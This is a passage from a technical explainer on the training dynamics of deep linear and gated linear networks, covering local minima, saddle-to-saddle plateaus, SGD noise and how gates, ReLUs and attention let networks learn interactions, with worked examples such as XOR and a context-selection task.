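The small network abx from earlier, with one weight per layer and a target of x, shows the idea of the proof. Both slopes are zero at a = b = 0, but this point is a saddle, not a local minimum. While a is zero, changing b does not affect the output. If b moves to 0.1, the loss stays the same, but the slope with respect to a becomes −0.1, so increasing a lowers the loss. This works however small the change in b, so there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close to the origin.

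Laurent and von Brecht apply the same reasoning to matrices. Let W be the product of all the weight matrices, and suppose that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. At a local minimum, the slope with respect to the last matrix is zero. If the earlier layers preserve all the information in the input, this implies that the slope with respect to W is also zero. If they lose some of it, a hidden layer has a direction that no input activates, and the weights leading out of that direction can change without affecting the output. As in the small network, a small change to these weights leads to another local minimum, where all the slopes must again be zero. That is possible only if the slope with respect to W is zero. In both cases, the network is at the global minimum because the loss is a convex function of W. If the hidden layers are instead at least as wide as the output, the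 same argument works with the layers in reverse order.

In *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) reach the same conclusion about depth with a different argument. They show that, for squared error, the local minima of a deep linear model correspond to those of a shallow one, so if the shallow model has no bad local minima, adding layers does not create any.

### Narrow layers and saddles

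The width condition matters more for cross-entropy than for squared error. A narrow layer limits the rank of W, and the set of low-rank matrices is not convex. For example, the matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zeros elsewhere both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. Over such a set, even a convex loss can have local minima that are not global. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, show that squared error avoids these minima only because of special geometric properties. With other smooth convex losses, a linear network with a bottleneck can have many of them.

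In the colour table, the inputs are eight indicators and the outputs are four logits, so hidden layers with four or more units meet the condition. At Sahasrabudhe's width of 128, a linear network that predicts one character at a time meets it with 36 logits, but one that predicts all four characters at once doesn't, because it has 144 logits and at least as many inputs. A network with 20,000 separate classes doesn't meet it either, because the hidden layer is narrower than both the outputs and the inputs, which are either 288 character indicators or 1,020 indicators for whole strings and selectors. In the cases that don't meet the condition, a linear network could be at a bad local minimum.

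For a wide enough linear network on the colour table, every local minimum has a loss of exactly log 4. Adding layers or training longer cannot bring the loss below this value. Gradient noise can push a network out of a poor local minimum, but here no other local minimum has a lower loss.

The theorems don't rule out that a linear network has stopped at a saddle instead. For example, the gradient is zero when all the matrices are zero, but that point is usually far from the minimum. Kawaguchi also proved that with two or more hidden layers, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles, so second derivatives don't give a direction of descent there. A network near a saddle may eventually leave it, as linear networks do when they learn in stages.

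### A logistic-regression test

Multinomial logistic regression is a linear network with a single weight matrix, a softmax and a cross-entropy loss. Since its loss is convex, a standard solver can find the lowest loss a linear network can reach, to any accuracy, without the saddles that complicate training a deep linear network. To check whether a stalled linear network has reached that loss, we can fit this regression to the same training examples and compare the two losses.

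The comparison is only valid if the regression has the same inputs and targets as the network. If the network reads six characters, the regression should get indicators for those six characters rather than one indicator for the whole string. If the network predicts a target one character at a time, the regression should also get the earlier characters of the target as inputs. The regression should not penalize large weights. AdamW shrinks the network's weights a little at every step, which can leave its loss slightly above the best linear loss even after it has converged.

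If the two losses agree, only a change in the architecture or the encoding can lower the network's loss further. If the regression reaches a lower loss, the network may be near a saddle or training slowly, or a narrow hidden layer may be limiting it. To check for a narrow layer, an experimenter can train a wider linear network on the same data. On the colour table, the regression's loss should stop falling at 1.386 nats. On the string task with a separate class for each target, the regression's loss should keep falling towards zero as its weights grow, because no finite weights give a loss of exactly zero.

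We can also check a trained network directly, without fitting anything. For networks that meet the width condition, *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) gives an efficient test of whether a point of zero gradient is a global minimum. For cross-entropy, convexity leads to a simple version that works at any width. A network with indicator inputs is at the best linear loss if, for every input value, the average probability it gives each answer over the examples with that value equals the answer's frequency among those examples.

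The marginal prediction passes this check on the colour table. Red is the correct answer in a quarter of the cases with z = 1, and the network gives it a probability of 1/4. The earlier linear network, which added 1 to the red logit whenever z = 1, fails because it gives red an average probability of 0.475 in those cases. The z-shuffle gap did not detect this network's use of z, but comparing probabilities with frequencies shows that the network can still improve by lowering the red logit at z = 1.

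## The plateaus that deep linear networks do leave

A deep linear network's loss can plateau far above the best linear loss, then drop suddenly. For networks with two weight matrices and squared error, Saxe and colleagues derived a formula for how long the plateau lasts, including the case where it never ends.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A network has to output 3x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The first two are linear relations, the first stronger than the second, and the third is a pure interaction.

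### One equation per mode

The inputs in this example are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. With whitened inputs and squared error, gradient flow depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix C, which holds the average of each output times each input. Here C has rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The last row is zero because x₁x₂ times x₁ is x₂, x₁x₂ times x₂ is x₁, and both average to zero.

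A singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. In the example, one mode links x₁ to the first output with s = 3, and another links x₂ to the second output with s = 1.

Under gradient flow, the two weight matrices obey

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

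where τ sets the unit of time and is the inverse of the learning rate. These equations are hard to solve in general because the modes compete for the hidden units. Saxe and colleagues removed the competition by choosing initial weights that give each mode its own direction among the hidden units, perpendicular to all the others. The modes then never interact, and each one behaves like the small network abx from earlier, with sx as its target:

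τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The difference a² − b² stays constant during training, so weights that start out equal remain equal. If we write u = ab for the strength of the mode in the network, the product rule gives

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for logistic growth. Its solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

where u₀ is the initial strength. The mode reaches half its final strength at

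t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits Fukumizu with an exact solution for such balanced initial weights as early as 1998.

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, but it starts so low that the loss barely changes. With u₀ = 0.0001 and τ = 1, the mode with s = 3 is half learned at t = 1.72 and the mode with s = 1 at t = 4.61. The loss from the two modes is ½(3 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)², where u₁ and u₂ are their strengths.

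| Time | Strength of the s = 3 mode | Strength of the s = 1 mode | Loss from the two modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The plateau between the drops is short here, but smaller initial weights lengthen it. With u₀ = 0.00000001, the half-learning times become 3.25 and 9.21, and the loss stays between 0.50 and 0.49 from t = 4 to t = 7. The drops don't get longer. With either initial value, the s = 1 mode takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength.

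The derivation assumes special initial weights, but real networks start from random ones. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared the formula with simulated training from small random weights, on 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features each. The formula approximated the linear network's learning curves well, and even those of a network with tanh activations, although they caution that this probably depends on the task. The 32 patterns are orthogonal, so a linear map can fit any outputs for them, and the task contained no interaction that the tanh network could fit but the linear one could not.

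### A mode with s = 0

The third output, x₁x₂, has no correlation with either input, so s = 0. The equation for u becomes

τ du/dt = −2u²

and its solution is u₀/(1 + 2u₀t/τ). The strength never grows. It shrinks, and so slowly that a mode starting at 0.0001 needs 5,000 units of time to halve.

For a single mode, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and its Hessian at a = b = 0 has eigenvalues s and −s. The origin is therefore a saddle whenever s is positive. Weak modes take longer to escape it because the downward curvature is proportional to s. When s = 0, the loss is ½(ab)², which is already at its minimum at the origin.

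In the example, the interaction adds a constant 0.5 to the loss of any linear network, on top of what its linear modes contribute. The total loss starts at 5.5, plateaus near 1.0 while the x₂ mode grows, and then falls to 0.5 and stays there.

In a finite dataset, the correlation between an interaction and the inputs is rarely exactly zero. With 10,000 random examples, it is typically about 0.01 by chance. A mode with s = 0.01 and u₀ = 0.0001 is half learned after about 230 units of time, but fully learning it lowers the loss by only ½s² = 0.00005. The network does escape a saddle, but the drop is too small to notice in the loss curve.

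The result for a pure interaction doesn't depend on the special initial weights or on whitening. If an output has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every input, the best linear prediction of it is zero, even if the inputs are correlated with each other. The condition has to hold for every input, because an input that is uncorrelated with the output can still improve the linear prediction when combined with another.

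The same conclusion holds for the colour table with cross-entropy loss. A linear network with all its weights at zero already makes the marginal prediction, which has the lowest loss a linear network can reach.

A linear network can also go through both kinds of plateau on one task. Suppose we add four names to the colour table that use four new colours in the same arrangement. The loss of a deep linear network with small initial weights starts near log 8 = 2.08 nats and stays there for a while. The name predicts which group of four colours contains the answer, a linear relation with one nonzero mode. Once the network learns this relation, the loss falls towards log 4 = 1.39 nats. It can't go any lower, because choosing among the four colours is still a pure interaction.

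### From saddle to saddle

After the x₁ mode in the example has grown and before the x₂ mode has, the weights are close to a point where the modes have strengths 3 and 0. The gradient is zero there, but the loss can still fall, so the point is a saddle. The network's combined matrix has rank 1 there because only one mode is active, whereas it has rank 0 at the origin. Training that passes near a series of saddles is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

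*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives the sequence from a closed-form solution for two-layer networks. Between drops in the loss, the network's output contains only the strongest modes, each at full strength. The time spent near each saddle is proportional to log(1/ρ), where ρ is the initial scale, while the time taken to move to the next saddle doesn't depend on ρ. The half-learning formula gives the same pattern.

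Starting from ordinary random weights is harder to analyze, particularly in deeper networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) covers linear networks of any depth with Gaussian initial weights and any differentiable convex loss. It proves that, as the initial weights shrink towards zero, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if it had one hidden unit per layer. This path leads to a saddle of rank 1. The theorem requires one mode to be stronger than all the others at the origin. Its conclusion then holds with probability 1 for two or three weight matrices, but the proof guarantees only a probability of at least 1/2 for more than three.

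They conjecture that training continues through saddles of rank 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a global minimum. One obstacle to a proof is that training might approach the next saddle from a direction that keeps it from escaping. Random initial weights make this unlikely at the origin, but the weights are no longer random when training reaches a later saddle. In networks with more than two matrices, the loss also has a more complicated shape around the later saddles. In a simulation, a network with four matrices had to fill in a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, and its loss went through three plateaus, as expected. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still describes the full sequence as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

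Jacot and colleagues also assume that the zero matrix is not a global minimum of the loss. Otherwise, the origin would not be a saddle. On the colour table the zero matrix is a global minimum, so the theorem doesn't apply and there is no first escape.

In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own pair of weights, and the output is the sum of the terms uᵢvᵢxᵢ. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) gives a complete proof that, for regression with squared error, gradient flow jumps from one saddle to the next until it reaches a global minimum, in the limit where the initial scale α goes to zero. The paper also gives an algorithm that calculates every saddle and jump time. In simple cases, an input with final coefficient β becomes active at a time of about ln(1/α)/|β|, so inputs with larger coefficients in absolute value become active first.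 If several solutions fit the data perfectly, training ends at the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

The number of active inputs doesn't always rise. In one example, the best coefficients for two correlated inputs, x₁ and x₂, are −0.2 and 2. The network first moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), because x₁ can partly stand in for x₂. It then jumps to (0, 1.6), switching x₁ off again, and finally to (−0.2, 2). *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to a broader class of two-layer diagonal networks and to deep ones with generic initial directions.

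### How far apart the modes must be

A plateau between two drops requires one mode to finish growing while the next is still small. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2026, calculated how small it is in a two-layer linear network with random initial weights of size ε. Near the origin, the weights along each mode grow as e^(st). The strongest mode, with singular value s₁, reaches a size of about 1 at t = ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then the weights along the next mode have grown from ε to about

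ε · e^(s₂t) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 0.01, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, this is 0.01^(2/3) = 0.046. The mode's strength is the product of two such weights, 0.002, so it contributes almost nothing yet. If s₂ were 2.7, the weights would already have reached 0.01^0.1 = 0.63, and the two drops would merge into one.

If all the singular values are equal, the network learns every mode at once, and in simulations by Zhang and colleagues only the initial plateau remained. A linear network with a single output has at most one mode, so it too can escape the origin only once. Once there are enough hidden units to represent all the modes, adding more has little effect on the timing, because the data, not the individual units, determine which direction grows fastest.

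### Depth and the size of the initial weights

In a network with L weight matrices, suppose that each contributes the same weight w to a mode. With τ = 1, the weight obeys

dw/dt = w^(L−1)(s − w^L)

Near zero, the right side is about s·w^(L−1). With two matrices, w therefore grows exponentially, and making the initial weight ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount to the wait. With three, the growth rate is proportional to w², so a weight that starts at α needs about 1/(sα) units of time. For any L greater than 2, the wait is about

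1 / ((L − 2) s α^(L−2))

Jacot and colleagues found the same power law for the first escape from random weights. The table gives the approximate half-learning time for s = 1.

| Weight matrices | Initial weight 0.01 | Initial weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The origin is still a saddle in the deeper networks, but it has no downward curvature. The term that lowers the loss is −s times the product of L weights, so all derivatives of order less than L are zero at the origin.

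Deeper networks are delayed partly because the mode starts out weaker. Four weights of 0.01 have a product of 0.00000001, compared with 0.0001 for two. Even if the product starts at 0.0001 at every depth, the half-learning times are about 4.6, 21 and 50 for two, three and four weights. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using an initial mode strength of 0.001 and the best learning rate for each depth. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. Learning times were also independent of depth with random orthogonal initial matrices, but not with scaled Gaussian ones.

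Accuracy can improve during the long first plateau. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) finds that, under idealized conditions, a linear network with three or more matrices can begin to classify inputs correctly while its outputs are still tiny and its loss has hardly changed, because the predicted class depends only on which output is highest. This requires a target that a linear classifier can reproduce, and a linear classifier cannot reproduce the colour table.

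Large initial weights remove the stages. In the equation τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), suppose a starts at 10 and b at 0. Then a² + b² stays near 100 throughout training, so u/s grows as 1 − e^(−100t), whether s is 3 or 1. Both modes are 99% learned by t = 0.05, with no plateau before or between them.

In a wide network with random weights, the combined contributions of many hidden units have a similar effect. Jacot and colleagues gave the initial weights a variance of n^(−γ), where n is the number of hidden units in each layer. If γ is below 1, a wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and its loss falls exponentially for suitable loss functions such as squared error. If γ is above 1, it starts close to a saddle, and the plateaus get longer as the network gets wider. At γ = 1, plateaus can still occur, but extra width doesn't lengthen them.

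Slower training in stages can be an advantage, because the stages favour solutions of low rank. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. With small initial weights, the error on the missing entries approached zero. With large initial weights, the networks learned matrices of almost full rank and did no better than predicting zero everywhere.

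Zhang and colleagues also found stages when training began from large weights that had low rank apart from a small random perturbation. The loss first fell exponentially as the modes already present in the weights adjusted. It then went through plateaus while the missing modes grew from the perturbation.

A linear network can't learn a pure interaction at any initial scale. If a starts at 10 and b at 0 with s = 0, neither weight changes. Larger random initial weights may therefore bring a linear network's loss to log 4 on the colour table sooner, but the loss will stay there. The optimizer can also shorten a finite plateau. AdamW, which Sahasrabudhe used, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small gradients near a saddle slow it less than they slow plain gradient descent.

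### Noise from random batches

Gradient flow uses the whole dataset at every moment, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step. Random errors in these estimates might be expected to push a network off a saddle sooner. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modeled SGD as gradient flow plus noise whose size depends on the current weights. They assumed whitened Gaussian inputs, balanced weights and modes that don't mix. Each mode then follows its own equation, which for two matrices and outputs without random errors is

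du = 2u(s − u) dt + √(8β) u(s − u) dB

Here β is the learning rate divided by the batch size, and dB is a random step with mean zero. The equation omits a small drift that the noise causes. Both terms in the equation contain the factor u(s − u), so the noise and the gradient both shrink toward zero near the saddle. The noise makes the mode grow a little faster at some moments and slower at others. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32, its standard deviation over one unit of time is about 2.5% of the steady growth.

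The published formula for the additional drift appears to be wrong near a saddle. For two matrices, it is 2β(s − u), which would push a mode away from u = 0. But if all the weights are zero, every example's gradient is zero, so SGD can't move them. For a single mode, the same model instead gives a drift of 2βu(s − u)², which vanishes at u = 0.

With two matrices, the noise along a mode peaks at u = s/2, where u(s − u) is largest. The mode reaches this value at its half-learning time, which is t = 1.72 and t = 4.61 in the example if we ignore the small effect of noise on the timing. With four matrices, the peak is at 0.6s. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the peak can predict when the network will have fully learned a mode. But it comes too late to be a warning that a plateau is about to end, because at u = s/2 the mode's contribution to the loss has already fallen by three quarters.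 Random errors in the target outputs, known as label noise, can hide the peak. For two matrices, the formula has a peak only if the standard deviation of these errors is at most s/2.

In their experiments with a six-layer linear network, SGD learned five modes in the same order as gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but took longer. They conclude that SGD noise "does not fundamentally alter the saddle-to-saddle dynamics". The evidence for the order is stronger than the evidence for the timing. In one comparison, SGD needed 200 time units to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous model needed only 30. The assumption that modes don't mix was also sometimes inaccurate.

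Without label noise, the gradient noise along a linear mode disappears once the network has learned that mode, but it can persist when the target is a pure interaction such as x₁x₂. A linear network's best prediction for x₁x₂ is zero, which is wrong by 1 on every example, although the errors average to zero. In this respect the interaction acts like label noise, even though the inputs determine it completely. Random batches can keep moving the weights around the best linear solution, which leaves the average loss slightly above the best linear loss.

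## How gates turn linear pathways into conditional computation

Many tasks combine a part that a linear network can learn with an interaction that it cannot. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes a small example. A network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and must output x₁ in context 1 and x₂ in context 2. The two contexts are equally common. For the input (0.8, −0.4), the correct output is 0.8 in context 1 and −0.4 in context 2.

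### The half that a linear network can learn

If c is +1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2, the target is

y = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + c(x₁ − x₂)/2

The first term is the average of the two candidate answers, which is linear in the inputs. The second term multiplies c by their difference. If x₁, x₂ and c are independent and x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, this term is a pure interaction, uncorrelated with any of the three inputs. A linear network therefore learns weights of 1/2 on x₁, 1/2 on x₂ and 0 on c. For x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = −0.4, it outputs 0.2 in both contexts. Under squared error, this average is the counterpart of the marginal prediction.

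The network's error is the second term. If x₁ and x₂ have unit variance, its mean square is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which is half the variance of y. If the loss is half the mean squared error, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 during training. This fraction depends on how often each context occurs. If context 1 has probability p, the best weights are p and 1 − p, and the mean squared error is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 the error is 0.18, because the weights mostly fit the more common context.

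### One pathway per context

Now give the network two linear pathways and a gate for each:

g₁ = (1 + c)/2 and g₂ = (1 − c)/2

Gate g₁ is 1 in context 1 and 0 in context 2, and gate g₂ is the reverse. The output is g₁(w⁽¹⁾·x) + g₂(w⁽²⁾·x), where w⁽¹⁾ and w⁽²⁾ are the weights of the two pathways. With w⁽¹⁾ = (1, 0) and w⁽²⁾ = (0, 1), the output is x₁ in context 1 and x₂ in context 2, and the error is zero. Both pathways are linear in x, and multiplying them by the gates produces the missing products, cx₁ and cx₂.

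Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen call this type of network a gated deep linear network. They draw it as a graph whose nodes are layers of units and whose edges are weight matrices. Each layer v computes

h_v = g_v Σ_q g_q W_q h_s(q)

where the sum runs over the edges q that lead into v, and h_s(q) is the activity of the layer where edge q starts. The node gate g_v can switch off the whole layer, and the edge gate g_q can switch off one of its inputs. On any single example the gates are fixed numbers, so the network applies a linear map to that example. It can compute a nonlinear function because different examples can get different maps.

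A ReLU unit also has this form. Its output max(0, w·x) equals w·x multiplied by a gate that is 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise.

### Why each pathway learns like a deep linear network

Take a pathway p with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and a gate g_p. With squared error, gradient flow changes the first matrix according to

τ dW₁/dt = ⟨g_p W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets are an average over the examples. The prediction ŷ is the sum of g_j W_j x over all the pathways j, where W_j is the product of the matrices along pathway j. The weights are the same for every example, so they can move outside the average:

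τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(⟨g_p y xᵀ⟩ − Σ_j W_j⟨g_j g_p x xᵀ⟩)

The gates now appear only in the correlations. The first correlation is between inputs and outputs, over the examples where pathway p is on. The second is between the inputs themselves, over the examples where p and j are both on. The equation otherwise has the same form as for an ungated deep linear network, so gating amounts to giving each pathway its own dataset. This simplification depends on squared error, because the cross-entropy gradient also contains the softmax probabilities, which two correlation matrices cannot summarise.

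In the context task, the two gated pathways are never on at the same time, so neither affects the other's training. The table gives the correlations for inputs with unit variance, along with those of an ungated pathway.

| Pathway, trained without the others | Input-output correlation | Singular value s | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| always on | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.71 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| on in context 1 | (1/2, 0) | 0.50 | (1, 0) |
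| on in context 2 | (0, 1/2) | 0.50 | (0, 1) |

The formula for the growth of a single mode still applies, except that the final strength is s/d, where d is the input variance averaged over all examples, with inputs counted as zero when the gate is off. For the gated pathways, s and d are both 1/2, so their strength ends at 1. Starting from a strength of 0.0001 with τ = 1, the gated pathways are half learned at t = 9.2 and the always-on pathway at t = 6.3. A linear network therefore makes progress on this task sooner than the gated one, but its loss never falls below 0.25.

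### XOR with four pathways

The context task leaves a linear network something to learn, but XOR does not. With inputs and outputs coded as +1 and −1, the average of y times each input is zero, and the loss of a linear network stays at 0.5. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen gave a gated network four pathways, each on for exactly one of the four examples. A single example always has some correlation between its inputs and its output. Here the singular value is √2/4 = 0.35 for every pathway, and the total loss is

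L = 1/2 − √2a + a²

where a is the strength that all four pathways share. As a grows from near zero to 1/√2, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0 along the same kind of curve as a linear mode.

They compared this formula with an ordinary ReLU network of 128 hidden units, trained from small random weights (initial scale 0.0002). In ten runs, the network's loss closely followed the formula, and its hidden units divided into four types matching the four pathways. So at least on this task, a network that has to find its own gates, as the ReLU network did, can learn as fast as one that starts with them.

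Two pathways could solve XOR faster than four. XOR in this coding is y = −x₁x₂, so one pathway could be on when x₁ = 1 and output −x₂, and another could be on when x₁ = −1 and output x₂. Each would have a singular value of 0.5 and, starting from a strength of 0.0001, would be half learned at t = 9.2 instead of 12.5. But a ReLU unit uses the same weights to set its gate and to pass on its signal. To be on for both examples with x₁ = 1 and off for the other two, it needs w₁ to be larger than |w₂|, so it mostly passes on x₁, although this pathway's output should depend only on x₂. Early in training, gradient flow changes only w₂ in such a unit, until the two weights are equal in size. The unit is then on for only one example, as in the four-pathway network.

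### Why shared pathways win

Several gating schemes can usually solve a task with zero error, and Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen asked which one gradient descent favours. They used a routing task with M kinds of input and M kinds of output, in which the network must map any kind of input to any kind of output, giving M² routes. One solution gives every route its own pathway. Another sends all the routes through one shared hidden matrix, with gates that choose only where the signal enters and leaves.

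The shared solution learns faster because the gradient on a matrix adds up over all the routes that use it. With M = 10 and every route in the training data, a dedicated pathway trains on only one of the 100 routes, while the shared hidden matrix trains on all of them. According to the paper's equations, the shared hidden weights then change 100 times as fast as those in a dedicated pathway with the same weights and error, and the input and output weights change 10 times as fast. If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown. The paper calls this competition a neural race.

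Sharing also lets the network handle routes missing from its training data. In simulations with M = 10, the error on these routes became low once the training data paired each kind of input with about 40% of the kinds of output. The threshold was similar for image data, including a version of MNIST with 10,000 routes made by permuting pixels and labels. Generalisation required small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights also fitted the training routes, but each kind of input kept its own hidden representation, and the networks failed on the new routes.

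The same reasoning explains why a network might learn an average answer first. Suppose a network for the context task has all three pathways from the table. The always-on pathway has the largest singular value, so with small enough initial weights it learns the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 while the gated pathways are still tiny. In context 1, the correlation between the remaining error and the inputs is only (1/4, −1/4), which has a singular value of 0.35. The loss therefore pauses near 0.25, the level where a linear network stops permanently, until the gated pathways have grown.

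### Who sets the gates

These results assume that the experimenter chooses the gates. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen treat them as part of the dataset, so each training example consists of an input, a target and a setting for every gate. They leave open how a network could infer the best gating for a task. Even in the test on new routes, the gates already specify which input to connect to which output.

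Fixed gates perform much of the computation. In the context task, the gated network is equivalent to a linear network with the four inputs g₁x₁, g₁x₂, g₂x₁ and g₂x₂, which already contain the products that a linear network cannot form. For the colour table, four pathways gated by z would amount to one indicator for every combination of name and selector, and this encoding turns the table into a simple lookup. Linear pathways are therefore enough once the gates are right, but this does not show that training would find those gates.

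A model can also adjust its gates during training. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) multiplies each hidden unit's input by a gain that depends on the task. The gains adapt faster than the weights. Keeping most gains near zero protects the weights of inactive units from changes made for other tasks.

### The gates that ReLU networks learn

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) started from trained ReLU networks and looked for gated linear networks with the same behaviour. Such a network always exists, since an experimenter can copy the on-off state of every ReLU unit into a gate. The copy is informative only if the units fall into a few groups whose members share the same gating.

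The paper's first task was XOR with a third input equal to Δ times the correct answer. For any Δ above zero, a linear network can solve the task from the third input alone. The paper compares two gating schemes. The first has one pathway for the positive examples and another for the negative ones. Both pathways learn from the third input, with a singular value of Δ/2. The second scheme has one pathway per example, with a singular value of √(2 + Δ²)/4. The scheme with the larger singular value learns faster, so one pathway per example is faster when Δ is below √(2/3), about 0.82, and two pathways are faster when Δ is above it.

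In simulations, ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever scheme was faster. At Δ = 0.5, for example, the singular values are 0.25 for the linear scheme and 0.375 for the XOR scheme, and the ReLU network learned a nonlinear solution even though a linear one was available. A task therefore may not require gating even if a network uses gating to solve it.

The second task is closer to the colour table. The network receives an object and one of three contexts, each as an indicator, and must output the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context, and others only in one. Jarvis and colleagues found that four pathways reproduced the ReLU network's loss curve and outputs. One pathway is always on and learns the average over the dataset. Each of the other three is on in two of the three contexts.

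None of the ReLU units specialised in a single context. Pathways that are on in two contexts can still produce a property that belongs to only one. Suppose, leaving out the always-on pathway, that a property should be 1 in context 1 and 0 in contexts 2 and 3. If the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 contributes 1/2, the one for contexts 1 and 3 contributes 1/2, and the one for contexts 2 and 3 contributes −1/2, the totals in contexts 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0. Each of these pathways trains on two thirds of the examples, whereas a pathway for a single context would train on one third. In simulations, a network with one pathway per context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network. With four and five contexts, each contextual pathway was on in all contexts but one.

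To recover the gates from a trained network, they recorded which examples switched on each hidden unit at regular points during several training runs, then grouped these records with k-means clustering. With four clusters, this recovered the always-on pathway and the three contextual ones, but with three it merged two of the pathways. The experimenter has to choose the number of clusters, for instance by adding clusters until the match with the ReLU network stops improving. The method also assumes that each group's gating stays the same throughout training.

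Jarvis and colleagues claim to prove that this gating pattern is the only one that matches the ReLU network, apart from reordering the units, but the proof seems to have a gap. Before the ReLU acts, a hidden unit's value is the sum of an object term and a context term, so it obeys the diagonal rule. With two objects and two contexts, a unit therefore can't be on for both combinations on one diagonal and off for both on the other. They conclude from this that a unit must gate by context alone or respond to a single example. But a unit with object weights 2 and 0 and context weights 1 and −1 has the values 3, 1, 1 and −1, so it is on for three of the four combinations, a case the proof does not cover. The close match between the loss curves is better evidence for the four pathways than the uniqueness claim.

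The exact solutions also assume that the correlation matrices of the pathways share their singular vectors and that the weights align with these vectors early in training. Adding a second hidden layer made the alignment assumption less accurate, and the timing of the drops varied across 100 runs. The gated network still showed a similar range of loss curves. Its always-on pathway aligned with the data around epoch 500, but its contextual pathways appeared only around epoch 12,000. Between those epochs, the network had learned the average but not how the answer depends on the context.

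### What can supply an interaction

An interaction needs some step that breaks the diagonal rule. If a and b can each be 1 or −1, the sum a + b obeys it, since 2 + (−2) equals 0 + 0. A ReLU applied to the sum changes the first diagonal to 2 + 0 and leaves the second at 0 + 0, which breaks the rule. For the context task, two ReLU units and an offset are enough if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ + c) + max(0, x₂ − c) − 1

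In context 1 the first unit gives x₁ + 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is x₁. In context 2 the units swap roles. The selector c puts one unit in its linear range and turns the other off, so the network needs no explicit product.

A multiplicative gate supplies the product directly, but only between the quantities it connects, so a network needs gates that depend on the right information. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) compares two kinds of gates in diagonal state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose hidden values update separately. One kind depends on the current input and the other on the hidden state, which carries information about earlier inputs. The models had to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it. For the one-dimensional case, the paper proves that state-dependent gates can solve such tasks and that gates based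 only on the input cannot. In experiments with larger models, networks with only input-dependent gates consistently failed, while those with state-dependent gates reached high accuracy.

Recurrence alone does not make inputs interact. If h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t and the hidden values start at zero, then after two steps they are ABx₁ + Bx₂, a sum of separate contributions from the two inputs. More steps add more terms of the same kind. A recurrent network needs an activation function or a gate for an earlier input to change the effect of a later one.

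Attention multiplies inputs in two places. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, and the output is a sum of values weighted by the scores. Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax before using them as weights.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the values of two tokens and the query comes from c. If the scores are 3c and −3c, the softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.9975 in context 1. For the input (0.8, −0.4), the output is 0.797, close to the right answer of 0.8. Attention without the softmax can solve this task exactly by giving the tokens scores of (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. These are the gates g₁ and g₂ from before, but here the network computes them from c with trainable weights.

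### Linear attention is not a linear network

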